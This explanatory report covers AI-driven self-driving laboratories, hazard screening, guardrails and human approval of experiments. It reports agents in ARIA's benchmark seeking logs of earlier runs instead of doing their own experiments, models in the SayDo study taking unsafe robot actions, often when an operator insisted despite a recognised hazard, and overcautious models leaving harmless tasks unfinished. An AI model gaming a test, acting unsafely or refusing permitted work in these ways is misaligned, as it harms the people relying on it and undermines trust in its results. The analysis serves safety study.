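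Before GPT-5 saw the earlier paper, it had already suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper's recipe. It made fundamental mistakes in only two of the 480 plates. In one of them, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work covered one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee changes to the protocol and handle the reagents. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

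The most disputed recent discovery involved no reported laboratory automation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. A full record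 of the agents' instructions would help show how much of the hypothesis came from people.

### Discovering the rules of invented worlds

ARIA tested whether language models can discover rules they could not have read about. Its system, Albert, explored five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules, which differed from those on Earth.

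One agent proposed hypotheses, a second chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment on simulated instruments. They repeated this until 24 hours had passed or the second agent judged the theory complete.

GPT-5.5 found all the rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the rules in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any other world. Both did much better than models from six months earlier.

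The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model that found one, two and four rules would score four, although its average was 2.3. Models also lost no points for submitting false rules. Both choices would matter to a scientist, who has no list of correct rules to identify the best run in a real laboratory.

In a second test, Albert had to find a good alloy by adjusting 40 quantities, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Some versions could write their own code or pass advice from one run to the next, but ARIA found surprisingly little automatic benefit from these additions. When it could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Some of Gemini's programs were too large to finish in the time allowed.

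In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of relying on their own experiments. ARIA does not consider this cheating, because old logs are useful evidence, but it had to isolate the runs from each other to keep the test fair.

### Who did what

The table classifies the systems by who or what carried out each task.

| System | Aim | Hypotheses | Selection | Running | Interpretation |
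|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Software, using a model and database from people | Fixed rule | Robot | Software; people checked one result by hand |
| Eve | People | Software that predicts activity | Fixed rule, or every compound in turn | Robot; people started some programs | Software; people confirmed TNP-470 |
| Mobile robotic chemist | People | People, who chose the ingredients | Bayesian search | Robot | Software |
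| A-Lab | People | Models trained on published recipes | The same models, then a fixed algorithm | Robots | Software; people later corrected it |
| Coscientist | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Robot; people moved plates | GPT-4 and people |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5, with checks by ordinary code | Robots; people prepared materials | GPT-5 and people |
| Claude agents | People, to a disputed extent | Agents and people, in disputed shares | No reported laboratory experiments | Agents searched databases | Function still unknown in October 2026 |
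| Albert | People | Language model | Language model | Language model, on simulated instruments | Language model |

### Speed from robots and speed from selection

A self-driving laboratory can save time in two ways. Its robots can run more experiments per day, and its software can reach the goal with fewer experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed measurements of the second effect. They use the acceleration factor:

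acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed with selection

Both methods have to reach the same result. The median acceleration factor was 6, usually with random choice as the reference. Adesiji and colleagues give a formula for how well random choice should do. After n random experiments, the typical best result beats a share s of all possible results, where:

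sⁿ = 1/2

The best of ten random experiments typically just reaches the top 6.7% of results, and the best of 60 just reaches the top 1.1%. With an acceleration factor of 6, a laboratory would reach the top 1.1% in ten experiments.

Selecting experiments tends to help more when there are more variables to adjust. In a simulated search for better ways to make palladium films, 100 selected experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. Comparisons using real experiments are less common. In one, researchers making solar cell films tested 85 sets of conditions chosen by Bayesian optimisation and 85 evenly spread ones. The conditions chosen by Bayesian optimisation produced four times as many good films.

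Another measure, the enhancement factor, divides the best result with selection by the best result of the reference method after the same number of experiments. It varies more than 100-fold between studies, partly because it depends on how much better the best material is than a typical one. It peaks at around 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The mobile robotic chemist's sixfold improvement compares the final mixtures with the starting ones, not with what another method would have found, so it is neither of these measures.

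The acceleration factor is based on the number of experiments rather than days, so it leaves out the robots' speed, which multiplies the gain. Suppose a chemist can run five experiments a day and a robot can run 50. With an acceleration factor of 6 and a robot 10 times as fast, the laboratory would reach its goal 60 times as fast as a chemist who chose experiments at random. But chemists don't choose at random, and if this one needed only a third as many experiments as random choice, the laboratory's selection of experiments would contribute a factor of 2 instead of 6, making it 20 times as fast overall.

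Eve can test more than 10,000 compounds a day with a fast enough assay, so it could screen its library of 14,400 in about a day and a half. Testing only a selected third to half of them would save a day at most, and the extra rounds of testing could use up that time. Selection mainly saves compounds, which matters if they are expensive. The A-Lab's robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Six of its 36 successes came from choosing recipes based on earlier results.

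Nobody can make this split for the work with GPT-5, because Smith and colleagues report no parallel campaign in which a simpler algorithm chose the mixtures on the same equipment. They did vary how they picked among GPT-5's valid designs. In some rounds another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs, and in others they picked at random. Costs fell in the random rounds too, and the best mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs.

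### Which tasks needed a standing aim

A system has a standing aim if it pursues an outcome over many steps and chooses its own actions. None of the laboratory systems set its own aim, and this may be hard to automate because a rule for choosing interesting questions requires a definition of "interesting". Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that more than a hundred research leaders have rated over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, yet they still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

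A fixed rule was enough to choose experiments when people could list the options and measure success with a number. Adam, Eve, the mobile robotic chemist and the A-Lab all worked this way. Their rules contained preferences, such as for low cost or high yield, but people wrote these down and could change them. In the Scientist AI design, the Scaffold could apply such a rule to the Predictor's forecasts.

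Proposing hypotheses didn't require a standing goal either. Adam generated its hypotheses from a database, and the A-Lab's first recipes came from models trained on published ones. GPT-5 suggested new ingredients during a longer task, but a model could have suggested similar ones in answer to a single question, and people had to buy the ingredients anyway.

Language models had a clearer advantage when something unexpected happened or nobody had prepared a list of options. Coscientist could repair its own program, which a fixed rule can't do. Albert's task is the strongest case for giving a system a lasting goal, because it had to keep testing ideas until it understood a whole world. But ARIA didn't compare Albert in these worlds with a predictor that answers questions while ordinary code chooses the experiments. Its results show that goal-directed agents can do some of this work, but don't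 establish that the work requires them. The agents that went looking for old logs show the risk of giving a system a goal without restricting how it pursues it.

The most serious dispute was over how the A-Lab's results were interpreted, and a standing aim would not have prevented it. The lab needed a better list of candidate materials and a stricter check on its conclusions. A system with a stronger goal of making new materials might have been even more likely to interpret an ambiguous X-ray pattern as evidence of one.

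### What published results leave out

Published successes probably make these laboratories look more autonomous and more effective than they are. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% had tried to measure performance against a reference. The median acceleration of 6 therefore covers only laboratories that measured and published it. If laboratories with disappointing results were less likely to do so, the true median is lower. Most of the comparisons also replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

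The size of a reported improvement also depends on the reference used. Smith and colleagues compared their mixtures with figures from another laboratory's paper and did not run the earlier recipe on their own equipment. They report that one mixture, tested on small plates, produced 188% more protein than the earlier recipe. But their eight measurements of that mixture averaged 0.72 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 0.38, and the figure for the earlier recipe, about 0.25 grams per litre, was estimated from a published graph. The best of thousands of noisy measurements also tends to look better than it is, although they reduced this problem by retesting their leading mixtures.

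Human help is harder to count. A paper can truthfully state that software chose every experiment, even if people fixed the stock solutions, replaced the DNA template and decided when the data were good enough to continue. Zitnik and colleagues write that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal" in AI-driven biomedical research. Laboratories could make the evidence much stronger by keeping a dated log of every human intervention, publishing failed runs, and comparing the software with a simple selection rule that uses the same robots and runs the same number of experiments.

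## Screening proposed experiments for hazards

A self-driving laboratory needs checks to replace the caution of a scientist working by hand, who can stop after noticing a cracked tube or a strange smell.

Suppose the generator proposes testing the compound on the strain that makes much more of the enzyme. The laboratory doesn't have this strain yet, so the protocol includes ordering a copy of the enzyme's gene. It also includes heating the compound in a sealed tube to dissolve it, which nobody has tried.

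### Five checks on one proposal

The proposal must be written as a structured protocol, a list of named steps with quantities, temperatures and times. *PUDA* (2026) describes a control system in which an AI agent picks commands from a reviewed list and fills in the numbers, but cannot rewrite the code that moves the hardware. The system can reject a command that isn't on the list, but a valid command can still be dangerous. *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and treats it as the central challenge for self-driving laboratories.

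Ordinary code then checks the protocol against rules on materials and equipment. *Safe-SDL* writes each rule as a function that must not exceed zero. For a 50-millilitre tube, the function is the volume minus 50, so a step that adds 60 millilitres gives a value of 10 and fails. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first runs the protocol in a simulated laboratory, with limits on volumes, stirring speeds, the robot's path and which chemicals may mix. These rules cover only what somebody has written down. A new compound is not on the list of chemicals, so the code must either refuse all new compounds or let them through.

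The gene synthesis company screens the order, and a predictor estimates the probability that the experiment will cause harm. Safety limits built into the equipment apply once the robots start. They matter because a correct protocol can become unsafe if conditions in the laboratory have changed. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, where the danger depends on what is in the sample and whether the rotor is sealed, and the centrifuge's own software typically records neither.

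*Safe-SDL* also proposes a controller that alters the AI's commands as little as possible to keep the equipment within its limits. If the tube must stay below 80°C, the controller could enforce this rule, in degrees per minute:

heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (80 − current temperature)

The rule allows heating of up to 2 degrees a minute at 60°C, 0.5 at 75°C and none at 80°C. If the AI proposes 3 degrees a minute at 60°C, the controller limits the rate to 2. This works only if the thermometer is accurate and the heater controls the temperature. A compound that released enough heat of its own could pass 80°C with the heater off.

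| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured protocol | Missing details and unknown commands | Valid commands with dangerous effects |
| Rules on materials and equipment | Anything that breaks a written rule | New compounds and mislabelled bottles |
| Sequence screening | Orders that resemble known dangerous sequences | What the laboratory will do with the DNA |
| Predicted probability of harm | Dangers that no rule mentions | Dangers that none of its theories includes |
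| Hardware limits | Unsafe temperatures, pressures and movements during the run | Anything without a sensor |

Much of this is still at the design stage. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes using *Safe-SDL* to check each action before and during a run, but its systematic hardware and safety tests have not yet been done.

### Rules on ordering DNA

An experiment can run without any accident and still produce something dangerous. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) makes this point when discussing AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary requests into molecular biology experiments. Such a laboratory reduces the practical skill its users need for both useful and harmful work. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, and they do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

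Sequence screening addresses part of this risk. A supplier compares each order with sequences of concern and checks who the customer is. The gene for a common bacterial enzyme should pass, but the supplier could not know that, if theory A is right, the finished strain will survive a compound designed to kill it.

In the United States, screening was voluntary until the government issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report on the policy. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from October 2027.

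Biosecurity experts quoted there welcome the policy but see gaps. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs and does not apply to benchtop machines already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must implement much of it but has no assurance of enough funding. The policy also does not cover privately funded laboratories. Congress could pass a law to include them, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that one has already been drafted.

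The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to influence suppliers elsewhere, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen too.

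Effective screening requires both wide coverage and accurate detection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

### Estimating harm under every plausible theory

No written rule covers heating the new compound, so the laboratory needs a prediction. Suppose three theories fit what is known about it.

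| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The compound is stable when heated | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| It breaks down slowly | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| It breaks down suddenly | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The average probability of harm is 0.0093, just below a 1% threshold. The Guardrail in the 2026 version of the Scientist AI relies on an averaged prediction like this one, so it could approve the experiment at that threshold.

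*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious guardrail, which uses the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. Here that probability is 0.4, so the guardrail refuses the experiment.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.016, the guardrail keeps the theory of sudden breakdown, because the combined probability is 1 and the theory's probability of 0.02 is above the resulting threshold of 0.016.

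Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the true risk. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every proposal at every time:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

If the three theories have equal priors and the laboratory accepts a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167.

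The proof depends on how far misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory. On average, one divided by that probability never rises as data come in. The same is true of a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. So there is at least a 95% chance that the probability of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior. That threshold is above α, so in that case the true theory stays among the plausible ones, and the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the true theory's.

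The bound holds even when each experiment depends on earlier results, as in a laboratory that chooses experiments adaptively. But it assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the probabilities are exact and that somebody has defined harm. It also requires a very small α if the true theory has a low prior. The Scientist AI's prior would give a theory 20 bits long a probability of about one in a million. For a δ of 5%, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and a single far-fetched theory could then block a harmless experiment.

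Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so explosions and winnings were both rare. When α was close to 1, it blocked few pulls and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. The cautious rule has the better guarantee, but this test gives little reason to expect it to work better in practice.

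In their safety argument for the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from missing data, and harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. The first exclusion applies to experiments on new compounds, because data on those compounds are missing.

### When the informative experiment is the risky one

If some theories predict that a tube will burst and others predict that it won't, a cautious guardrail will block the experiment that could settle the question. The probability of the sudden-breakdown theory then stays at 0.02, so the guardrail will block the same experiment next time.

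The 2024 paper lists this kind of overcaution as an unsolved problem. Some theories may keep predicting harm from a harmless action however much data the system has. The paper suggests having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, but this would help only with actions the mentor is willing to try.

A safer experiment can often answer the same question. The biologist could heat a few milligrams of the compound behind a shield, where even a sudden breakdown would do no damage. Suppose a sensor would detect a burst of heat with probability 0.9 if the compound breaks down suddenly, and 0.05 otherwise. If the sensor detects no burst, the probability of sudden breakdown falls from 0.02 to about 0.002. The guardrail then drops that theory, which leaves 0.005 as the highest estimate of harm, so the full experiment can go ahead.

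This small test, like the calibration run in the earlier example, is valuable only because it makes another experiment possible, so a greedy generator would never propose it.

### Expanding outward from safe conditions

Safe Bayesian optimisation builds this caution into the search. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and moves outward as it learns.

Suppose the program is looking for the temperature at which the most compound dissolves, and the pressure in the tube must not exceed 10 bar. At 50°C the pressure is at most 4.5 bar, allowing for measurement error. If each extra degree adds at most 0.2 bar, every temperature up to 77.5°C is safe, because 4.5 + 27.5 × 0.2 = 10. The program tries 70°C and finds a pressure of at most 6.5 bar, which extends the safe range to 87.5°C.

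A setting inside the safe range is worth testing if it might be the best one or might extend the range. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains that SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting that meets either condition. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents a later version with a proof that the search eventually covers everything it can reach by safe steps, to within a chosen accuracy. But SafeOpt will not find the best conditions if they lie beyond a band of unsafe ones. *GoSafe* (2021) notes that SafeOpt's guarantee extends only to the best setting connected to the starting point.

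The safety estimate depends mostly on the assumption that pressure rises by 0.2 bar per degree. Suppose the pressure is really 6 bar at 70°C and 7 bar at 75°C, but above 75°C the compound starts to break down and each further degree adds 1 bar. At 85°C, which the program classifies as safe, the pressure would be 17 bar.

SafeOpt needs a less intuitive assumption, a limit on how irregular the unknown function can be. Fiedler points out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that working versions of SafeOpt typically use rules of thumb that invalidate its guarantees. A corrected version restores them, but only if someone knows the limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms that depend on this limit are safe in practice. Fiedler's alternative, LoSBO, uses a limit on steepness instead,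 like the 0.2 bar in the example. An engineer may know the steepness limit for a familiar machine, but probably not for a compound that nobody has heated.

### How well current models recognise hazards

A language model could help with screening if it recognises hazards reliably. LabSafety Bench tests this with multiple-choice questions and realistic laboratory scenarios. None of the 19 models in its published results scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

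Multiple-choice questions can make models look safer than they are. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contains 164 tasks photographed in real laboratories with a robot's cameras. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 92.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 76.4. People scored 87.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 53.7 when they had to find the hazard, explain it and plan a safe response without a list of answers. In *LabOPBench* (2026), the best of eight models got about half of the marks on experiment safety, based on only 21 questions.

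These tests do not show what a model does once it controls a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six current models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one laboratory task, a colleague asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge. The fridge is for reagents, and the sample records show that one item is a dangerous bacterial culture. Each model faced 11 such tasks in several forms, from a question in a chat to control of a simulated robot arm.

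Across all the models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models never exceeded 10%. Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%, with no clear trend. When controlling the arm, it rarely carried out the original instruction but often complied when the operator insisted.

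In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models' output had identified the hazard before they acted. Code that blocked the robot whenever a model flagged a serious hazard would have prevented many of these actions, which supports separating judgement from action. Alt suggests a similar safeguard, a monitor that checks each movement against the laboratory's records.

Caution also interfered with harmless tasks. With the simulated arm, the GPT models left 20% and 28% of them unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. The simulator caused some failures, and 11 tasks are too few for precise comparisons. Still, every model either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the hazardous cases or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

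### Why most alarms are false

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 proposals, 10 of them hazardous, and a screen catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, the screen catches 9.5 hazardous proposals, misses 0.5, and raises about 200 false alarms (2% of 9,990), so only about one flag in 22 is correct.

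An average of 0.5 misses means a 40% chance of missing at least one. A second screen with the same accuracy can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the laboratory combines the screens. The table assumes the screens make independent mistakes.

| The laboratory flags a proposal if | Hazards missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only screen flags it | 0.5 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
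| Either of two screens flags it | 0.025 | 396 | 1 in 41 |
| Both screens flag it | 0.975 | 4 | 9 in 13 |

Two language models trained on similar data may well miss the same hazards, in which case the second adds little. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, therefore want to combine different kinds of check, including a predictor such as the Scientist AI, conventional software controls and independent verifiers. When an experiment is flagged, the software in their design can add safeguards, request a revised plan or pass the decision to a person instead of refusing it.

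The false-alarm rate matters as much as the share of hazards caught. If a screen wrongly flagged 20% of harmless proposals, close to the GPT models' failure rate on harmless tasks, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and only one flag in 211 would identify a real hazard. Alt designed those tasks to resemble hazardous ones, so a typical batch of proposals should cause fewer false alarms. The 95% catch rate is also uncertain. It describes hazards that arise by accident, and someone trying to get a dangerous experiment approved would look for the 5% of hazards that the screen misses.

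### Harm that builds up

A series of experiments can be dangerous even if each one passes screening. If 1,000 experiments each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In the slot-machine test, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

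Ordinary code could add up the predicted probabilities of harm and stop the laboratory when the total reaches a limit. If the predictions are right, the chance of at least one harmful event can't exceed this total, even if the events are linked. With a limit of 1%, a laboratory could run 1,000 experiments only if their average risk was 0.001% or less, and few predictors could distinguish that from 0.01%.

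Side effects can also accumulate physically. If each experiment adds 0.1 litres of waste to an empty 10-litre bottle, the 101st makes the bottle overflow, yet a rule that limits only the volume of a single experiment would allow all of them. The laboratory needs a record of how much waste is already in the bottle and what it contains, since two harmless leftovers may react with each other.

Comparing each experiment only with the previous one hides gradual change. If a rule allows each batch to be up to 5% larger than the last, after 50 batches the laboratory could be making more than 11 times the original amount, and a larger batch loses heat less easily. Comparing every proposal with the first approved batch would reveal this growth. The Guardrail could miss it if it only estimated how much one more experiment would add to the risk, so the Scaffold should also query the risk of the whole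 series.

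## Human approval of experiments and what it costs

Automatic checks can estimate an experiment's risk, but people still have to decide whether it is worth running. The 2025 plan for the Scientist AI leaves this decision to human researchers, who can approve experiments in four main ways.

| Form of approval | What the reviewer sees | When the robots wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each experiment | One complete protocol, with its purpose, predicted results and hazards | Before every experiment |
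| Each batch | A summary of many experiments, such as a map of a 96-well plate | Before every round |
| Pre-approved range | Limits on materials, amounts, equipment and spending, before the software has proposed anything | When a proposal falls outside the limits |
| Flagged cases only | The proposals that an automatic screen has flagged, with its reasons | When the screen flags something |

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested a pre-approved range at the University of Toronto. An AI agent had to find out which of 28 reaction mixtures, already prepared by people, had produced the most dye. A researcher approved the goal, method, number of measurements and list of mixtures once, and the agent then chose what to measure next. Over almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples without a message from the researcher. If each sample had needed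 approval, the instrument could have stood idle for much of that time.

The software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's requests, including one to start measuring before the researcher had switched the agent on. But the campaign's limits could be changed without going through the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every mixture measured and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record.

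The limits also affected how the agent searched. In replays of the same data, it typically measured the best mixture on about its seventh attempt when it was allowed few measurements. In the one replay that allowed all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best mixture on its 21st. None of the checks assessed chemical hazards, so a reviewer would have to consider them before approving the range.

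### Rounds lost to waiting

Suppose a robotic laboratory needs four hours to run a round of experiments and choose the next, so it can complete six rounds a day. If waiting for approval adds an average of eight hours to each round, a round takes 12 hours and the laboratory completes only two a day.

An average wait of eight hours for approval is realistic even with a conscientious reviewer. If the reviewer worked from nine to five every day and answered immediately during those hours, requests arriving at random times would wait 5.3 hours on average. With weekends off, the average would be about 15 hours.

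A pre-approved range recovers most of the lost time. If it covers 90% of rounds, the average cycle takes 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8 hours, which allows five rounds a day.

Reviewing only flagged experiments could save even more if the rest of the plate doesn't have to wait. Suppose each round has 96 experiments and the screen flags 2% of them, nearly all false alarms. The screen then has an 86% chance of flagging at least one experiment in a round. If the whole plate has to wait for review, the laboratory completes about 2.2 rounds a day, hardly more than if someone had to approve every round. The software should therefore set the flagged experiments aside and run the others.

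A reviewer could also approve a plan with branches. If each experiment has two possible results, a three-round plan contains seven experiments (one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third), and the robots run three of them. With one eight-hour wait per plan, the laboratory completes 3.6 rounds a day. Longer plans soon become too much to review, since a six-round plan contains 63 experiments.

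Waiting for approval matters far less when the experiment is slow. An eight-hour wait adds only 2.4% to a cell assay that takes 14 days. Zitnik points out that tests in biomedicine are often slow and costly. A careful review would therefore cause the least relative delay in many of the laboratories with the most to lose from a bad experiment.

### Larger batches, fewer approvals

A laboratory can reduce the number of approvals by running more experiments in each round. But it can't use the result of one experiment to choose another in the same round, so it may need more experiments in total. The table uses the earlier example of finding the lowest dose that stops the bacterium from growing, to within 1/1,024 of the possible range, assuming that the robots can test all the doses in a round at once.

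| Doses tested per round | Rounds | Total experiments | Time without approval | Time with approval of each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 hours | 120 hours |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 4 hours | 12 hours |

Testing three doses per round instead of one takes five more experiments. It saves 20 hours without approval and 60 hours with it, so waiting for approval makes larger batches more attractive.

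The loss can be much smaller in practice. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) replayed data from six chemical reactions. After 50 experiments, the best yield their program had found was on average within about two percentage points of the maximum, whether it chose one, two, five or ten experiments at a time. For reactions like these, a chemist could approve five batches of ten instead of 50 separate experiments with almost no loss of yield.

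### Approvals the law requires

Some approvals are required whether a person or a program proposes the experiment. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must generally also wait 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration. In the European Union, authorities have 40 working days to decide on a project that uses animals, and can take another 15 if it is complex.

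European rules on genetically modified microbes combine several forms of approval described above. A laboratory must notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for such work. After that, it can start new work in the lowest risk class without notifying them again, as long as it records its risk assessments. Work in the two highest classes needs written consent, and the authorities must decide within 45 or 90 days, depending on what they have already approved for the premises. Robots could therefore start growing the strain with extra enzyme immediately if it belonged to the lowest class.

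These are legal deadlines, and actual waits can be longer if an application is incomplete. Local ethics and biosafety committees set their own timetables. A legal approval usually covers a whole project. If the laboratory applied once, a wait of forty working days, or eight weeks, would add about 15% to a year of 14-day assays. If it had to apply before every assay, each 14-day round would take 70 days. An adaptive laboratory therefore needs an approval broad enough to cover experiments nobody has thought of yet.

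### What people add to the choice

Approval is worth waiting for only if the reviewer improves the decision. Shields and colleagues compared people with software in an online game. Fifty chemists and engineers from universities and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb looked for the highest-yielding conditions for a reaction used to make a drug. They could run up to 20 rounds of five experiments, choosing from 1,728 combinations of conditions whose real yields the researchers already knew.

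Twenty-eight of the 50 players came within 1% of the best yield, while a Bayesian optimisation program found the best yield in every run. The players did better in the first round, when the program chose at random, but after the fifth round the program was ahead on average. Many players stopped early, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. Shields and colleagues therefore made an assumption they describe as unrealistically generous, that all of these players would have found a perfect yield in their next round. Under that assumption, the difference between people and program was no longer significant.

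They also started the program from the players' first choices, which improved its early results but made little difference later. The more important human contribution came before the game, when chemists used experience, earlier tests and software that grouped similar molecules to cut roughly a million plausible combinations down to the 1,728 that the program could search.

A human veto could have made the program's results worse. All three of the best combinations included an unconventional ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst. A reviewer who rejected unfamiliar ligands would have prevented the program from finding any of these combinations.

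Scientists seem to prefer familiar hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses about the questions in their own recent papers, and obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they cared more about how likely a hypothesis was to be true than about its novelty or feasibility. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, however highly they rated them.

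This preference can conflict with choosing informative experiments. Even a perfect test of a hypothesis that is 95% likely to be true provides only 0.286 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if the hypothesis is 50% likely. However, the scientists surveyed were describing what they would pursue in their own work, where they lose time if a project fails. They might be more adventurous when approving a cheap robotic experiment.

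The experts were also willing to give weak ideas low scores. Language models asked to judge the same hypotheses rated nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, and their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the experts'. Replacing the human reviewer with a language model would therefore remove much of the criticism.

People can also correct a system while it works. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, recorded every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents during three experiments totaling more than 50 hours. About half of all decisions drew on input from another team member, and 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one member. But these figures count agents as well as the scientist, so they don't measure how much the scientist contributed.

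### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Most of the evidence of this bias comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's judgement with a known diagnosis.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

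Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, though they were free to ignore it.

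Other studies found much weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias of about 7% among pathologists. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work, which offers a partial explanation for the weaker results.

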